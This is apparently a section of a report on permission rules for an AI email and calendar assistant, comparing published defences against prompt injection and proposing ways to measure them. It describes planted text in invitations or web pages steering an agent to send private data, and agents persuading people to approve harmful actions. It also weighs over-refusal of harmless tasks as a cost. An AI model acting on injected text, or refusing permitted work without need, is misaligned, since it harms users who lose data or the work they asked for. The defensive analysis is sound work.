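These rules are specific enough to determine many of the assistant's permissions. Outside text enters the session when the assistant opens a message or calendar entry that someone else wrote.

| Action | Before outside text enters | Afterwards | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's calendar for the requested day | Runs and is logged | Runs and is logged | Low-risk reads, Surapani and colleagues |
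| Read every colleague's calendar | Impossible | Impossible | Ban on broad access, ASD's ACSC |
| Email the boss | Runs | Runs if the boss is a trusted recipient; otherwise needs approval | Rule of Two, Meta |
| Email someone outside the company | Needs approval | Needs approval of the full draft | High-risk actions, Surapani and colleagues; checked drafts, Meta |
| Delete an event or change who can see the calendar | Needs approval | Needs approval | High-risk actions, Surapani and colleagues |
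| Send an email that outside text prompted | Doesn't arise | Impossible, unless the user overrides the refusal once | Calendar example, Surapani and colleagues |
| Open a web address that the agent composed | Runs, but the page counts as outside text | Impossible | Limits on web requests, Meta |

Almost every calendar contains other people's entries, so the "afterwards" column applies to most of the assistant's work. The boss's schedule could therefore go out without approval even if an invitation had altered it. The Copilot Cowork case suggests that recipients should be trusted only if the mail program also doesn't load outside images from the agent's messages.

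Willison's rule would be stricter than Meta's about outside email. Once the assistant had both private data and a stranger's text, Willison's rule would remove its ability to send the message, whereas Meta's would let it send the message after a person had checked the draft. No row limits aggregation, because no published rule specifies which conclusions the assistant may draw from the mail and calendar entries it is allowed to read.

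### Where the principles conflict

Meta relies on human approval for the most dangerous actions, as do Surapani and colleagues. But OWASP lists misplaced trust in agents as a risk, because an agent's confident explanation can persuade someone to approve a harmful action. Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning blindly, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Surapani and colleagues propose showing the approver what data the action uses and which sources influenced it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, more detailed approval prompts reduced unsafe approvals but didn't eliminate them.

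Removing people altogether may not be an option. Surapani and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and interrupt. The Act doesn't prescribe a prompt before each action, so an organization could focus more on letting people stop an agent and withdraw its authority.

People disagree more sharply over whether a model can act as the judge. Meta hopes oversight agents might eventually provide the supervision its rule requires. After Anthropic published its August results for auto mode, Anthropic employee Thariq Shihipar suggested the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like to believe this, but is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

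Willison argues that blocking 99% of attacks is a "failing grade" in application security, since attackers will look for the remaining 1%. This is a strong reason not to rely on a model alone to stop theft. The argument is weaker for accidents, because nobody is searching for the mistakes the model misses. In the OVERACT tests, having models justify each planned call and dropping the unjustified ones reduced unnecessary access to private data by 43%.

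Fixed rules can also be incomplete, as the flaw in Claude's web tool showed. But a developer can correct a fixed rule and then test that it still blocks the same route. This is a reason to use fixed rules to block actions that must never happen, even if a model has to judge the rest.

The agencies' advice also conflicts with the demand for general-purpose agents. An inbox usually contains sensitive data, so a strict reading of "non-sensitive tasks" would rule out the mail assistant. Meta admits that some popular uses don't fit its rule easily, such as background tasks where nobody is available to approve actions. The six isolation patterns also involve a choice between flexibility and stronger guarantees.

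Meta's focus on sessions offers a partial compromise. A product could handle many kinds of work while giving each session only the permissions for one task. One session might research restaurants on the web, and another might use the private calendar to choose a date. But if the second session needs the first one's results, text planted on a website could come with them.

### How to measure a design

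A success rate against attacks means little alone, because a design that refuses every action stops every attack. Surapani and colleagues' criteria for least-privilege mechanisms also include the quality of the audit trail and compatibility with existing identity systems. For the mail assistant, a test could measure:

- **Attacks stopped:** how often planted text fails to cause harm, including text from an attacker who knows the defence.
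- **Harmless actions refused:** how many legitimate calls the system blocks, and how many tasks remain unfinished as a result.
- **Burden on the user:** how many prompts each task produces, how long they take to answer, and how many dangerous requests people approve.
- **Delay:** how much longer tasks take than with the same agent without the controls, including the slowest cases.
- **Quality of records:** whether someone using only the log can establish who authorized an action, which rule allowed it and which text influenced it.

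OVERACT adds a measure of excess access, which divides the number of tools the agent called by the smallest number it needed. An agent that calls five tools when two would do scores 2.5. An agent can score 1 and still choose the wrong tools, for example by calling the calendar and contacts when it needed the calendar and mail. OVERACT therefore also measures the share of necessary tools that the agent called, which is half in this example. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest excess of the seven models, at 1.18, but it also missed the most necessary tools.

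The right balance between stopping attacks and allowing harmless tasks depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose 100 of 100,000 tasks contain an attack. One design stops 99% of attacks and refuses 20% of harmless tasks, while another stops 95% and refuses 2%. The stricter design lets one attack through instead of five, but it refuses 19,980 harmless tasks instead of 1,998. That is about 4,500 more refusals for each additional attack stopped, which might be worthwhile for large payments but probably not for meeting confirmations.
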